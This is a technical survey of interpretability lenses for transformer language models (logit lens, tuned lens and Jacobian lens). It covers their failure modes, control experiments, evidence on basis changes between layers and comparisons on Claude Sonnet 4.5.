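A lens reading with common words at the top can be correct. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) reports that in every model tested, at least one token was among the ten most likely predictions in more than 10,000 of 50,000 contexts. These frequent predictions were the models' real outputs, and most were line breaks, commas and words like "the" and "and". They also varied with the type of text. Pythia's most frequent predictions on one dataset had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in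 that dataset, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books. If a lens favors the same tokens regardless of the type of text, bias is the more likely explanation.

### Confident error

The spread of the logits determines how confident a random reading looks. The two largest of 50,257 random logits with standard deviation σ are typically about 0.22σ apart. With σ = 1, the top token is only about 1.25 times as probable as the next. With σ = 10, the gap is 2.2, so the top token is about nine times as probable as the next and typically has well over half of the total probability, even though the ranking is just as random.

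A large σ can arise in several ways. Some published versions of the lens omit the normalization, and a state ten times the usual length then has ten times the usual σ. Normalization removes that effect, but long read-out directions and large gains can still spread the logits out. Entropy falls quickly as σ grows. For GPT-2's vocabulary, it drops from 14.9 bits at σ = 1 to 12.7 at σ = 2 and to 9 or 10 at σ = 3.

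Outlier coordinates can make a reading both biased and highly confident. If one of 768 coordinates is 100 times as large as the others, it makes up 93% of the squared length, and normalization shrinks the other coordinates to about a quarter of their usual size. A gain of 10 on that coordinate would spread the logits enough for one token to take most of the probability on almost any prompt. Macocco and colleagues found evidence that high gains and biases in the final normalization help produce the last layer's outliers, so the gains may not be harmless when the lens applies them to an earlier layer.

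A rotation can also align a state with the wrong token's read-out direction, as it did with Rome. A random rotation is very unlikely to do this in a wide model. Systematic changes are more worrying, because a layer might use one token's read-out direction to store something unrelated. The lens would then give a clear reading that changes with the prompt but is wrong.

### How they look on the grid

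| | In one cell | Across many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Unrelated tokens with similar probabilities | The top token keeps changing, and the right token's average rank is near the middle of the vocabulary |
| Bias | A familiar set of tokens, with high or low confidence | The same tokens return on unrelated prompts |
| Confident error | One token far ahead of the rest | The top token may change with the prompt and can look plausible |

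Noise can persist from one layer to the next because each layer keeps most of the previous state. If two successive states have a cosine of 0.9, their accidental logits also have a correlation of about 0.9. The same meaningless token can therefore stay on top for several layers, and rerunning the prompt will reproduce it exactly. The cells in a long vertical run of one word are not independent, so the run is weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings would be.

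### Controls

A random-rotation baseline shows what top logits, entropies and ranks arise when a state points in a random direction. To build it, a researcher normalizes each state, multiplies it by a random orthogonal matrix, applies the model's real gains and unembedding, and repeats this with many matrices. Because the baseline uses the real read-out directions, it accounts for their uneven lengths and close neighbors, which the formula for the floor ignores. It does not account for outlier coordinates, because rotation spreads them out, as Elhage and colleagues' kurtosis test showed. A reading caused by an outlier can therefore easily stand out from the baseline. States from unrelated prompts are a better comparison for identifying such readings.

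The baseline should match the real case as closely as possible. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret in high dimensions, and compares rotations toward the read-out directions with random rotations of the same size. In five 12-layer models of width 768, the test rotated the vectors that attention mixes across positions. A 10-degree rotation toward the read-out directions increased the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random one. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16 because the random rotation also did serious damage. Without the random rotations for comparison, the 40-degree result would have looked like the stronger one.

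*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the logit lens could decode 38.7% of a specially designed model's feed-forward units into a recognizable kind of token. Counting units that were readable through either the logit lens or a learned change of frame raised the figure to 65.3%. A second attempt also gives noise another chance to pass as readable, so a fair baseline would include a second attempt through a random rotation. About 35% of the units were unreadable either way, so a wrong frame is not the only reason for a poor reading.

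The shuffled-label control keeps the readings but scores each prompt against another prompt's answer. If "Paris" ranks as high on questions about Italy as on questions about France, its rank is not evidence that the state contains the answer. The substitute answers should be of the same kind as the real ones, because a general bias toward city names would make the correct capital outrank random vocabulary entries even if the state didn't contain the answer. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often chance pairings score as well as the real ones.

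Averaging the logits at one layer over many unrelated prompts estimates the constant term w_t·m for each token. Subtracting this estimate from a new reading shows which tokens the current prompt raises above their usual level. If the prompts were all questions about France, the average would include the signal for "Paris", and the subtraction would remove it.

Averaging the lens's probabilities over many inputs helps to separate noise from bias. Pure noise averages out to a nearly uniform distribution, which has about 15.6 bits of entropy for GPT-2's vocabulary, while a bias toward a few tokens lowers the entropy. The divergence between the lens's average and the model's own average doesn't separate the two. If the model's average distribution had 10 bits of entropy, a uniform lens average would diverge from it by 5.6 bits, which would count as bias even though the lens favored no token.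 The 4 to 5 bits that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B could therefore reflect noise, bias or a mixture.

A confident but wrong reading can pass all three controls if the misread direction changes reliably with the answer. Suppose a layer stores "France" along the read-out direction for "wine". The token "wine" would beat the random rotations, appear on prompts whose answer is "France", and remain after subtracting the average. An edit along that direction, like those on the Dallas prompt, could still expose the error.

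## Do trained models change basis between layers?

Nobody builds random rotations into an ordinary transformer, so poor lens readings from a trained model need another explanation. The usual one is that the layers come to use different frames during training. It rests on three premises:

1. The hidden state at the layer in question already contains the information.
2. The information lies along directions that the unembedding doesn't read.
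3. A fixed map, the same for every prompt, carries those directions to the read-out directions.

If all three are true, the logit lens fails only because it uses the wrong coordinates, and applying the map before the unembedding would fix it. If the middle layer doesn't contain the information yet, no change of coordinates can produce it. If the information is present but no fixed map recovers it, the later layers must do further computation that depends on the prompt, and it is debatable whether the middle layer contained the answer at all.

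The premises can hold for one kind of content and fail for another in the same model. Zahedi and colleagues edited a model's states using J-lens directions, which come from one average map per layer. These edits usually worked for countries but rarely for antonyms, although copying the whole state worked for both. Either no fixed map of this kind works for antonyms, or the state contained only the original word and later layers computed its opposite.

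### Failures in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The explanation grew out of failures on models other than GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, another family of open models, and tried running the model's last layer on the state before decoding it:

W_U N(h_ℓ + F_(L−1)(h_ℓ))

If the last layer alone did the converting, this version should work well, but Belrose and colleagues report that it helped only partly. On a passage from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The last layer could still do the converting, since it never receives such early states in normal use and may handle them badly.

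Belrose and colleagues suggest two main causes. One is that the logit lens replaces all later updates with zero, although their average over many prompts may be far from zero. The model can learn to rely on that average as a constant. Suppose the later layers of the four-city model add (4, 0) on every prompt. A state of (−1, 1) then becomes (3, 1), which predicts Paris, but the lens ranks Rome and London joint first. No direction has changed, and adding (4, 0) to the state corrects the reading. An offset like this biases the lens on every prompt, so even without a change of basis it could account for part of the 4 to 5 bits of bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

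The other cause of noisy readings is representational drift, a change of basis between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured it in Pythia 12B by computing the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The paper then compared layers by flattening their matrices into vectors and taking the cosine between them. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. The paper concluded that the logit lens might misread earlier layers and added a learned change of basis for each layer, which became the tuned lens. A map fitted to one layer also tended to do worse on layers whose covariances differed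 more, so the drift seems to affect decoding.

But covariance is indirect evidence about the basis. Like the principal directions in SliceGPT, it shows which directions the states vary along, not which directions the model uses to store a given token. A layer that adds new content changes the covariance even if it leaves everything already in the residual stream unchanged.

The logit lens seems to fail on BLOOM and OPT 125M for a different reason than on GPT-Neo, so grouping the three as cases of one failure is misleading. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the current token often ranks first. A state in an unrelated basis would decode to unrelated tokens, so these layers must keep the current token fairly close to its read-out direction. Information about the next token may be absent, weaker than the current token's, or not aligned with its own read-out direction.

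Knowing a model's family also isn't enough to tell whether the logit lens will work on it. The Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B share an architecture, training data and code, but Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's ability to predict the next token varied more across these models than the tuned lens's did.

### Concept directions that turn with depth

More recently, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked the directions of 17 types of concept across the layers of 29 model architectures. For each of the 493 combinations, Henry compared the concept's direction at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which it forms. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%, so how far a direction moves depends on the concept, the model or both.

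These figures show that directions change in many models, but they don't show that the models rotate anything. If a concept starts along one direction and later layers add a vector about 3.4 times as long at right angles to it, the sum also has a cosine of 0.285 with the original direction, even though the original vector hasn't changed. Measurement error also lowers the cosine, and the direction is probably hardest to estimate at the start, where the concept has only begun to form.

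Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked at the layers themselves. They used each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the next state for a small change in the current one, and split it into the identity matrix, which represents the skip path, and a remainder R:

J_ℓ = I + R_ℓ

The directions that one block amplifies most were mostly unrelated to those that the next block amplifies most, as we would expect if blocks made roughly independent additions to a shared stream. The exception was in the middle layers of a trained OLMo model, where the overlap peaked at 3.8 times the baseline. Oskin also reports that rotation dominates the early layers, while the late layers are closer to symmetric. A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes without rotating it, so most of the rotation would happen well before the layers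 where the logit lens usually works.

### How the answer arrives in a small transformer

Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* tests the rotation premise most directly. It uses 12-layer, 125-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 small design, trained from scratch on web text. Nine runs differed only in their random seed, and the measurements come from the five that produced usable models.

In these models, concept directions turn by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. To check whether they turn together, Oskin fitted a Procrustes rotation to about 250,000 ordinary hidden states and applied it to the concept directions, which were not used in the fit. Leaving them out matters because a rotation can map any 50 perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other 50. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation fitted to a few dozen concept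 directions would match them closely even if they did not turn together.

The rotation predicted the concepts' directions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, versus 0.76 when assuming they didn't change. For directions of equal length, 0.93 corresponds to an average error of roughly 15 degrees. One rotation per layer therefore accounts for about half of the angle by which the directions change, and it worked nearly as well on inputs that Oskin hadn't used to fit it.

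The map between neighboring middle layers is fixed and close to a rotation. This rotation doesn't explain why the logit lens fails, because it leaves the angle between the states and the read-out roughly constant until the last layers. It moves content from one set of directions that the lens reads poorly to another. The rotation may have no function. Oskin approximated each layer's write as a matrix times the state and measured how much of that matrix was antisymmetric, which is the part that rotates the state. The share was 0.675 to 0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix.

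The final prediction emerges mostly through changes other than rotation. On average, the logit lens ranks it first from layer 9.2 onward, though at 39% of positions it does so only at the last layer. Over layers 8 to 11, where most positions settle, the best rotation accounts for only 0.38 of the change in the states. Of the resulting state, 64% is at right angles to anything the rotation could produce, and the states grow to 1.74 times their earlier length. When Oskin inserted a real rotation between two layers as a control, the same method recovered it perfectly.

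Direct logit attribution similarly shows that the last few feed-forward networks contribute almost all of the winning token's logit, with about a third coming from the last one. Each network also promotes other tokens, but those contributions mostly cancel, while the contributions to the winning token add up.

Oskin concludes that the model writes its answer along the read-out directions rather than rotating existing content onto them. The tuned lens can't distinguish these two possibilities, because a map that decodes a middle state works equally well in either case. Bhattacharya and Kolli, whose work Oskin cites, provide some outside support. They split the changes in six instruction-tuned models in the same way and found that the part no rotation explained was largest at the last step.

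### Was the answer absent?

If most of the final state is new, it is tempting to say that the answer was absent until the last layers wrote it. A poor Procrustes fit doesn't show this. Suppose the state (0, n, s) contains an irrelevant number n, with a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, and a number s, with a standard deviation of 1, that determines the answer. Both average zero and vary independently, and the unembedding reads only the first coordinate. A layer now reads s and writes 5s there:

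(0, n, s) → (5s, n, s)

The state already contained the answer, and a fixed linear map predicts the new state exactly. But the best rotation accounts for only about a third of the change, because a rotation can't enlarge s while leaving n unchanged. The typical length of the state also grows by a factor of 1.4. A researcher who saw only the rotation's poor fit and the growth in length might mistake the change for newly computed content.

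Oskin's fit therefore rules out a rotation as the main step to the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the answer the earlier layers had already computed. The number of dimensions in use supports the same conclusion about rotation. Neither rotating the states nor scaling them uniformly changes the share of variance along each principal direction. In Oskin's models, however, the states vary along roughly ten effective dimensions in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the end. A rotation cannot produce this increase, but a map that stretches some directions more than others can.

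*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) seems to partly support the fixed-map premise. Oskin reports that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the state it received, regardless of what the model is about to predict. He thinks this part mainly maintains the stream, and finds that a few dozen neurons and attention channels account for 90% of a typical prediction. If he is right, a fixed map could reproduce most of a layer's output and still miss the part that determines the token.

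### Are the middle layers really off-axis?

The August paper passes each component's output through the final normalization and the unembedding, then measures the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits to find out where the component writes. The logits from attention are 75 to 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer. The logits from feed-forward components stay near 85 degrees for most of the network and fall to about 55 degrees at the output.

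An angle near 90 degrees doesn't mean that the unembedding discards the write, though Oskin interprets it that way. In the four-city model, a write of (0, 2) gives Rome a logit of 2 and Berlin −2, while a final state of (3, 0) gives Paris 3 and London −3. The two sets of logits are at right angles, but the unembedding still converts the write into evidence for Rome. The measured angles show that attention rarely writes toward the eventual prediction, but they don't measure how much of each write the unembedding converts into logits.

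*Through the Looking Glass* has better evidence. Oskin finds the direction that represents each token at each layer by substituting candidate tokens at one position in many texts and using the states that enter the feed-forward network. Oskin then tests whether what one component writes matches what a later component reads. When Oskin described the write with the unembedding and the read with the later layer's directions, the correlation was −0.02, which would suggest that the components weren't connected. With the later layer's directions used for both, the correlation was 0.28, and the connections beat a random control 76% of the time. The layers pass information along directions that the unembedding describes badly, although 0.28 is a modest correlation.

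A comparison of two of the August models, trained from different seeds, gives a further reason to doubt middle-layer readings. Oskin aligned the models by their read-out directions, but their concepts were still about 90 degrees apart at every layer, the same as for a random orientation. If both models kept each concept near the same tokens' read-out directions, this alignment should have brought the concepts together too. A poor match between the read-outs can't explain a result this close to chance, because they matched with an R² of 0.81.

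### Turning attention toward the read-out

Oskin's rotation comparison, described earlier, also tests whether a model depends on keeping content off-axis. Oskin rotated the value vectors, which attention averages across positions. Rotating them 10 degrees toward the read-out did 64 times as much damage as rotating them the same amount in a random direction. At 20 degrees the ratio was 84, ranging from 71 to 107 across the five models.

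Oskin then repeated both turns with the averaging removed, so that every position kept only its own value vector. The ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14.

His explanation is that the off-axis placement keeps attention from immediately changing the predictions. In the four-city model, suppose earlier positions contain information about Paris and London that the current position needs to collect. If the value vectors lay along the read-out directions, the average that attention collects would immediately change the current position's logits. If they lie along a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, the average can stay there until a later layer uses it.

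The experiment is good evidence that these models rely on where attention's values point. The control is less conclusive than the ratios suggest, because removing the averaging stops attention from moving any information between positions. That must do serious damage by itself, and a badly damaged model may respond similarly to both turns. Heavy damage had already narrowed the difference in Oskin's 40-degree test. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to feed-forward networks, which average nothing across positions but write just as far from the final logits through most of the model. Oskin suggests that they write there because attention has already put the content they use there. He describes the protective role as an inference from the rotation test.

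All of these measurements come from one author, one small architecture and one training corpus. Four of the nine runs failed, and their geometry looked different. *Through the Looking Glass* extends some of Oskin's methods to twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, but it leaves out models with the GPT-NeoX design, such as Pythia. Attention and the feed-forward network run in parallel in those models, but his methods assume that they run in sequence. The covariance drift that Belrose and colleagues describe comes from Pythia 12B, so his results neither confirm nor contradict it.

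### Neurons that keep their meaning

A result from Anthropic's fellows program seems to be evidence against a change of basis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis. Their companion post, *Part 2* (2026), compares a neuron's output vector to a steering vector that the context switches on.

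If each layer used its own basis, a neuron's output should change meaning when moved to another layer. In the earlier notation, a vector u at layer ℓ would correspond to Q_mQ_ℓᵀu at layer m, so adding u unchanged would be wrong there. Their finding is therefore evidence against the idea that models change the basis of the whole stream from layer to layer.

The skip path is a reason to expect this, because layer 20 receives a vector from the stream without any information about which earlier layer wrote it. Moving the write to layer 19 mainly prevents the layers in between from processing it. *Through the Looking Glass* reaches a compatible conclusion, except near the ends of the network. A vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction at the unembedding, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Away from the ends, Oskin says, the stream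 carries a vector in the same coordinates in which the model wrote it.

This is compatible with concept directions that turn by 29 degrees per layer, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose a neuron writes a vector of length 1 that marks a prompt as being about France. The next layer responds with related information, in a vector 0.55 times as long and at right angles to the first. The direction that distinguishes French prompts from others has turned by 29 degrees. If five more layers each add a vector at right angles to everything so far, in the same proportion to the current length, the direction ends up 63 degrees from where it began. But the original vector is still in the stream, and a neuron that wrote it a layer later could have much the same effect. If the layers respond similarly to other concepts, a single rotation will fit most of the change.

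Covariance, by contrast, depends on everything in the stream, including outliers and content unrelated to the concept, so it can drift even when a neuron's output has a stable effect. The three results would conflict only if an earlier direction stopped working in later layers. A researcher could check this by measuring the direction for "France" at layer 5, using it to edit states at layer 9, and comparing the effect with that of the direction measured at layer 9.

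A fixed basis for neurons doesn't make the logit lens reliable either. A vector can have the same downstream effect from many layers without lying near the read-out direction of any token it promotes. One example is the third coordinate of the four-city model, which later layers treat as "the answer is Paris". Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons' outputs with the J-lens, not with the unembedding alone.

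### Telling absent, off-axis and rotated information apart

When the logit lens fails to find an answer in a middle layer, a researcher can first subtract that layer's average state and add the last layer's average. If this repairs the reading, the problem was a constant offset and no change of basis is needed. If it doesn't, the researcher can combine a probe, a Procrustes fit and activation patching to narrow down the reason.

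| Where the answer is | Probe on new examples | Procrustes fit, then unembedding | Patch along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | No direction to patch |
| Off-axis, but not through a rotation of the whole state | Succeeds | Fails | Changes the output if the model uses the answer |
| Rotated along with the rest of the state | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes the output if the model uses the answer |

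Each test can mislead when used alone. A probe that learns a separate rule for every capital can succeed on a state that contains only the country, by learning that "France" goes with "Paris". A stricter probe learns one map from hidden states to read-out directions using some countries, and is then tested on the capitals of others. If it succeeds, the capital was probably present, and the fixed-map premise holds for this kind of fact. If it fails while the ordinary probe succeeds, the state may contain only the country.

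The Procrustes fit needs a lot of data. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 parameters, so the researcher should fit it on one set of texts, test it on another, and compare it with random rotations and with leaving the activations unchanged. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this method to isolate the steps of a logical deduction. It fits a rotation from each layer to a target layer on a sample of the training data, applies the rotation to new inputs, and attributes the remaining changes to reasoning. Among the assumptions it lists are that the relevant facts are linearly decodable and that the deduction itself is nonlinear. A layer that only amplified one coordinate, like the one that turned s into 5s, would break the second assumption, and the method would count the amplification as a step of reasoning. Fitting an unrestricted linear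 map as well exposes such cases, because it can reproduce an amplification that a rotation can't.

The Oakland patches showed that copying a whole state is a poor test of whether the answer itself is present. Patching only along the probe's direction is more specific, though the edit should also leave the country or city intact. If the output changes to the new capital while a probe for the original place still succeeds, the model is using the capital itself at that layer. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found a copy that the model doesn't use, or the model may recompute the capital from the place name in a later layer.

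## Lenses that translate between layers

A researcher who suspects that a middle layer stores its information off-axis can put a map between the hidden state and the unembedding. Most lenses of this kind have the form

W_U N(A h_ℓ + b)

where A is a matrix with d rows and d columns and b is a vector. The logit lens uses the identity matrix for A and zero for b. The tuned lens learns both from data. The Jacobian lens calculates A from the model's derivatives and has no b. Apart from the normalization, a token's logit is then w_t·(A h_ℓ) = (Aᵀw_t)·h_ℓ, so choosing a map for a layer amounts to choosing a new read-out direction for every token at that layer.

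### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues train one matrix A_ℓ and one offset b_ℓ per layer and call the pair a translator:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The offset accounts for what the later layers add on every prompt, and the matrix corrects for representational drift. The model's weights stay frozen. Each translator starts as the identity map, so the lens is initially a logit lens. Training reduces the average KL divergence D(p‖q_ℓ), where p is the model's final distribution and q_ℓ is the lens's. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

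Keeping the unembedding fixed makes the lens much smaller. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's translator matrix has 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues trained new unembeddings, they needed more data and often got worse predictions.

They measured the predictions by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models they tested, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it was far less biased toward particular tokens. On BLOOM 560M, it also did better when both lenses kept the model's last layer, so a trained translator improves on keeping the last layer alone, which was nostalgebraist's earlier fix for GPT-Neo.

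Translators trained on a model also work on fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On test conversations published by Anthropic, translators trained only on LLaMA predicted Vicuna's output about as well as translators trained on Vicuna. On general web text, the LLaMA translators increased the divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This fits Sweeney's finding that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's coordinates in place.

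Very different learned matrices A_ℓ can produce similar predictions, so a learned matrix is not a reliable measurement of how the model changes basis. Pettyjohn and colleagues restricted the matrix on GPT-2 Small to the identity plus a correction of rank 64, which can depend on only 64 directions of the state. Its average KL divergence from the model's output was 0.600, compared with 0.543 for an unrestricted matrix. Yet the unrestricted matrix does not contain roughly the same 64-direction correction. The best rank-64 approximation to its correction captures only 59% of the correction's squared size. Substituting that approximation for the full correction raised the last layer's divergence by 54%, whereas the matrix trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the unrestricted matrix's divergence there.

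The two lenses also gave different readings, agreeing on the top token at only 70% of positions, averaged over the 12 layers. A third lens had as many parameters as the unrestricted one and predicted the output slightly better, but those two agreed on the top token only 79% of the time. The top token from a tuned lens therefore depends partly on how the researcher trained the lens, especially in early layers, where agreement is lowest.

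The rank-64 result also implies that most of the mismatch affecting GPT-2's predictions is much simpler than a change of basis that rotates the whole stream. A random rotation of 768 dimensions differs from the identity in nearly every direction, so a rank-64 correction could not undo it. GPT-2 is an easy case, though, since the logit lens already works well on it.

### Can a trained map supply what the state lacks?

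Suppose a middle layer contains "France" and later layers look up "Paris". A translator can learn to map the direction for "France" to the read-out direction for "Paris". The tuned lens would then rank "Paris" first at a layer where the model has not yet looked it up.

Belrose and colleagues partly address this by training the lens to match the model's own output, not the correct answer. Training therefore doesn't push the lens to learn facts the model hasn't learned, which should prevent it from giving the right answer where the model gives a wrong one. But the lens can still give the model's answer too early, because the training objective rewards every layer's translator for matching the final output.

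"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on directions that the model uses. Its method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output the most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Removing a direction means replacing the hidden state's component along it with that component's average. The paper then measures how much the model's own output changes when each direction is removed from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens while barely affecting the model.

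A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether the lens's and the model's predictions change in the same way when the content of the ten most influential directions is replaced with content from another text. The changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Both experiments make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on information the model doesn't use. But a translator that turns "France" into "Paris" would give the same results. Removing "France" would disrupt the predictions of both the lens and the model, and replacing it with "Italy" would shift both predictions toward "Rome". The experiments therefore don't show that the token the lens ranks first is already present in the state.

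This doesn't matter for some purposes. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer after which a model's top prediction stops changing, and compared this depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same question. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report and higher than the logit lens's on eight, including two where the logit lens gave a negative correlation. They also used the tuned lens's layer-by-layer predictions to detect prompts containing hidden instructions to give a wrong answer. Detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but on those five it did no better than a simpler method that measures how unusual the middle layer's state is.

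### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the J-lens, a method for finding the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method estimates this from how a small change in the state would affect the last layer.

A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each coordinate of the final state and each coordinate of the middle state. For one position, we can build it from the single-layer Jacobians I + R_k that Fernando and Guitchounts studied. Passing through all the remaining layers multiplies these matrices:

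∂h_L/∂h_ℓ = (I + R_(L−1)) … (I + R_ℓ) = I + Σ_k R_k + Σ_(k>j) R_k R_j + …

The identity matrix describes the skip path, which carries the change to the end unaltered. Each R_k is one later layer's response, and each product R_k R_j is layer k's response to what layer j wrote. The logit lens keeps the identity and drops everything else. The J-lens keeps all the terms and averages them over many contexts:

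J_ℓ = E[∂h_L/∂h_ℓ]

Its reading is W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

The average also includes effects on later positions. Attention carries these effects, because the skip path connects each position only with itself. Weighting every pair of positions equally therefore shrinks the identity term. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs in which the affected position is at or after the changed one, and only 128 of those pair a position with itself. The published pseudocode instead sums the effects over all affected positions, then averages over the changed ones. This makes the matrix's entries 64.5 times as large, a factor that the final normalization removes. In that version, J_ℓ is exactly the identity plus the average total effect of the later layers.

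Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, far less text than the tuned lens needs. But each sequence requires one backward pass for every coordinate of the final state. A backward pass calculates derivatives by working back from the output to earlier layers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last sometimes makes the readings noisier.

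### What an average derivative captures

A change of basis at a middle layer does not change the J-lens's readings. If the layer stores Q_ℓh_ℓ instead of h_ℓ and later layers undo the rotation, the lens's average Jacobian becomes J_ℓQ_ℓᵀ, and the lens computes J_ℓQ_ℓᵀQ_ℓh_ℓ = J_ℓh_ℓ. The J-lens would therefore work as well on nostalgebraist's imaginary model, which has a rotation at every layer, as it does on GPT-2. A tuned lens could also learn to undo the rotation, though it might take longer to train because it starts from the identity.

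The J-lens can also decode information along a single off-axis direction. Suppose the four-city model has the state (0, 0, 2), and a later layer copies the third coordinate to the first. The logit lens gives every city the same probability. The J-lens accounts for this copy, which turns the state into (2, 0, 2), so it ranks Paris first.

Other behavior of the later layers defeats it:

| What the later layers do | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
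|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a rotation of the whole state | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Copy the third coordinate to the first | No signal | Right | Right |
| Add (4, 0) on every prompt | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Write (2, 0, 0) whenever the third coordinate is positive | No signal | Roughly right | No signal |
| Copy the third coordinate, but reverse its sign on half the prompts | No signal | No signal | No signal |

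"Right" means the lens recovers the final prediction. The J-lens misses the constant offset because a constant has a derivative of zero. It also misses the all-or-nothing response because a small change in a positive third coordinate doesn't change what the layer writes. It fails in the last case because the positive and negative effects average to zero. The tuned lens fails there too, unless the state indicates which prompts reverse the sign.

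The main objection to the average Jacobian is that a model may send the same content to different outputs depending on the question, which one fixed matrix can't represent. Researchers could instead calculate a separate Jacobian for each prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does something similar with Llama 3.2 3B, using a "detached Jacobian." According to Gurnee and colleagues, this method exactly reconstructs the model's output as a linear function of the particular input.

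But a matrix that reproduced the whole remaining computation would be less useful as a lens, because it would return the model's final prediction from every layer once we added up the contributions from all positions. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate what a concept generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it on one prompt. If a state contains "Mars", some prompts lead the model to say "red" and others "planet" or "fourth", but many make the word "Mars" itself more likely, so the average should favor "Mars". However, the J-lens may miss content that the model nearly always transforms in a context-dependent way, which may be why Zahedi and colleagues' edits usually failed on antonyms.

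Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, helps explain how the J-lens differs from a trained map. If the middle states follow a multivariate normal distribution and the final state depends on nothing else, the average Jacobian equals the matrix found by fitting a linear map from the middle state to the final state by least squares. In a transformer, the final state also depends on other positions. An answer might arrive through attention from an earlier word while the current state contains a trace of it that later layers ignore. A trained map can use this trace to predict the answer, but the J-lens gives it no weight because changing the trace would not change the output.

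### Intermediate concepts in Claude

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, Sonnet 4.5 copies a sentence about a painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens gives "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. In the last layers, it gives the rest of "crookedly". Neither number appears in the model's output.

Another comparison used a question that the model answers "red" after identifying Mars. The J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but unrelated fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only further down its ranking. A trained map can be expected to produce the answer prematurely in this way.

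To compare the lenses systematically, they wrote six sets of prompts, each with an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how high each lens ranked the concept at a chosen position, using each lens's best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and by a large margin on the other four. It needed only ten sequences of text to beat both alternatives. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two sets. There, the next token at the chosen position was a period or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token would do little to make it show the concept.

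The order reverses if the goal is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every layer, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's weaker prediction an advantage, since they want to find the information the model is using rather than the token it is about to output.

Further experiments tested each lens's directions by editing hidden states. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Part of this difference is expected, because the J-lens finds directions with strong effects on the output. Swapping one concept for another is a stricter test, because the model must give the specific answer that goes with the new concept. Swaps using J-lens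 directions succeeded more often than swaps using the other two lenses' directions in Claude models of three sizes.

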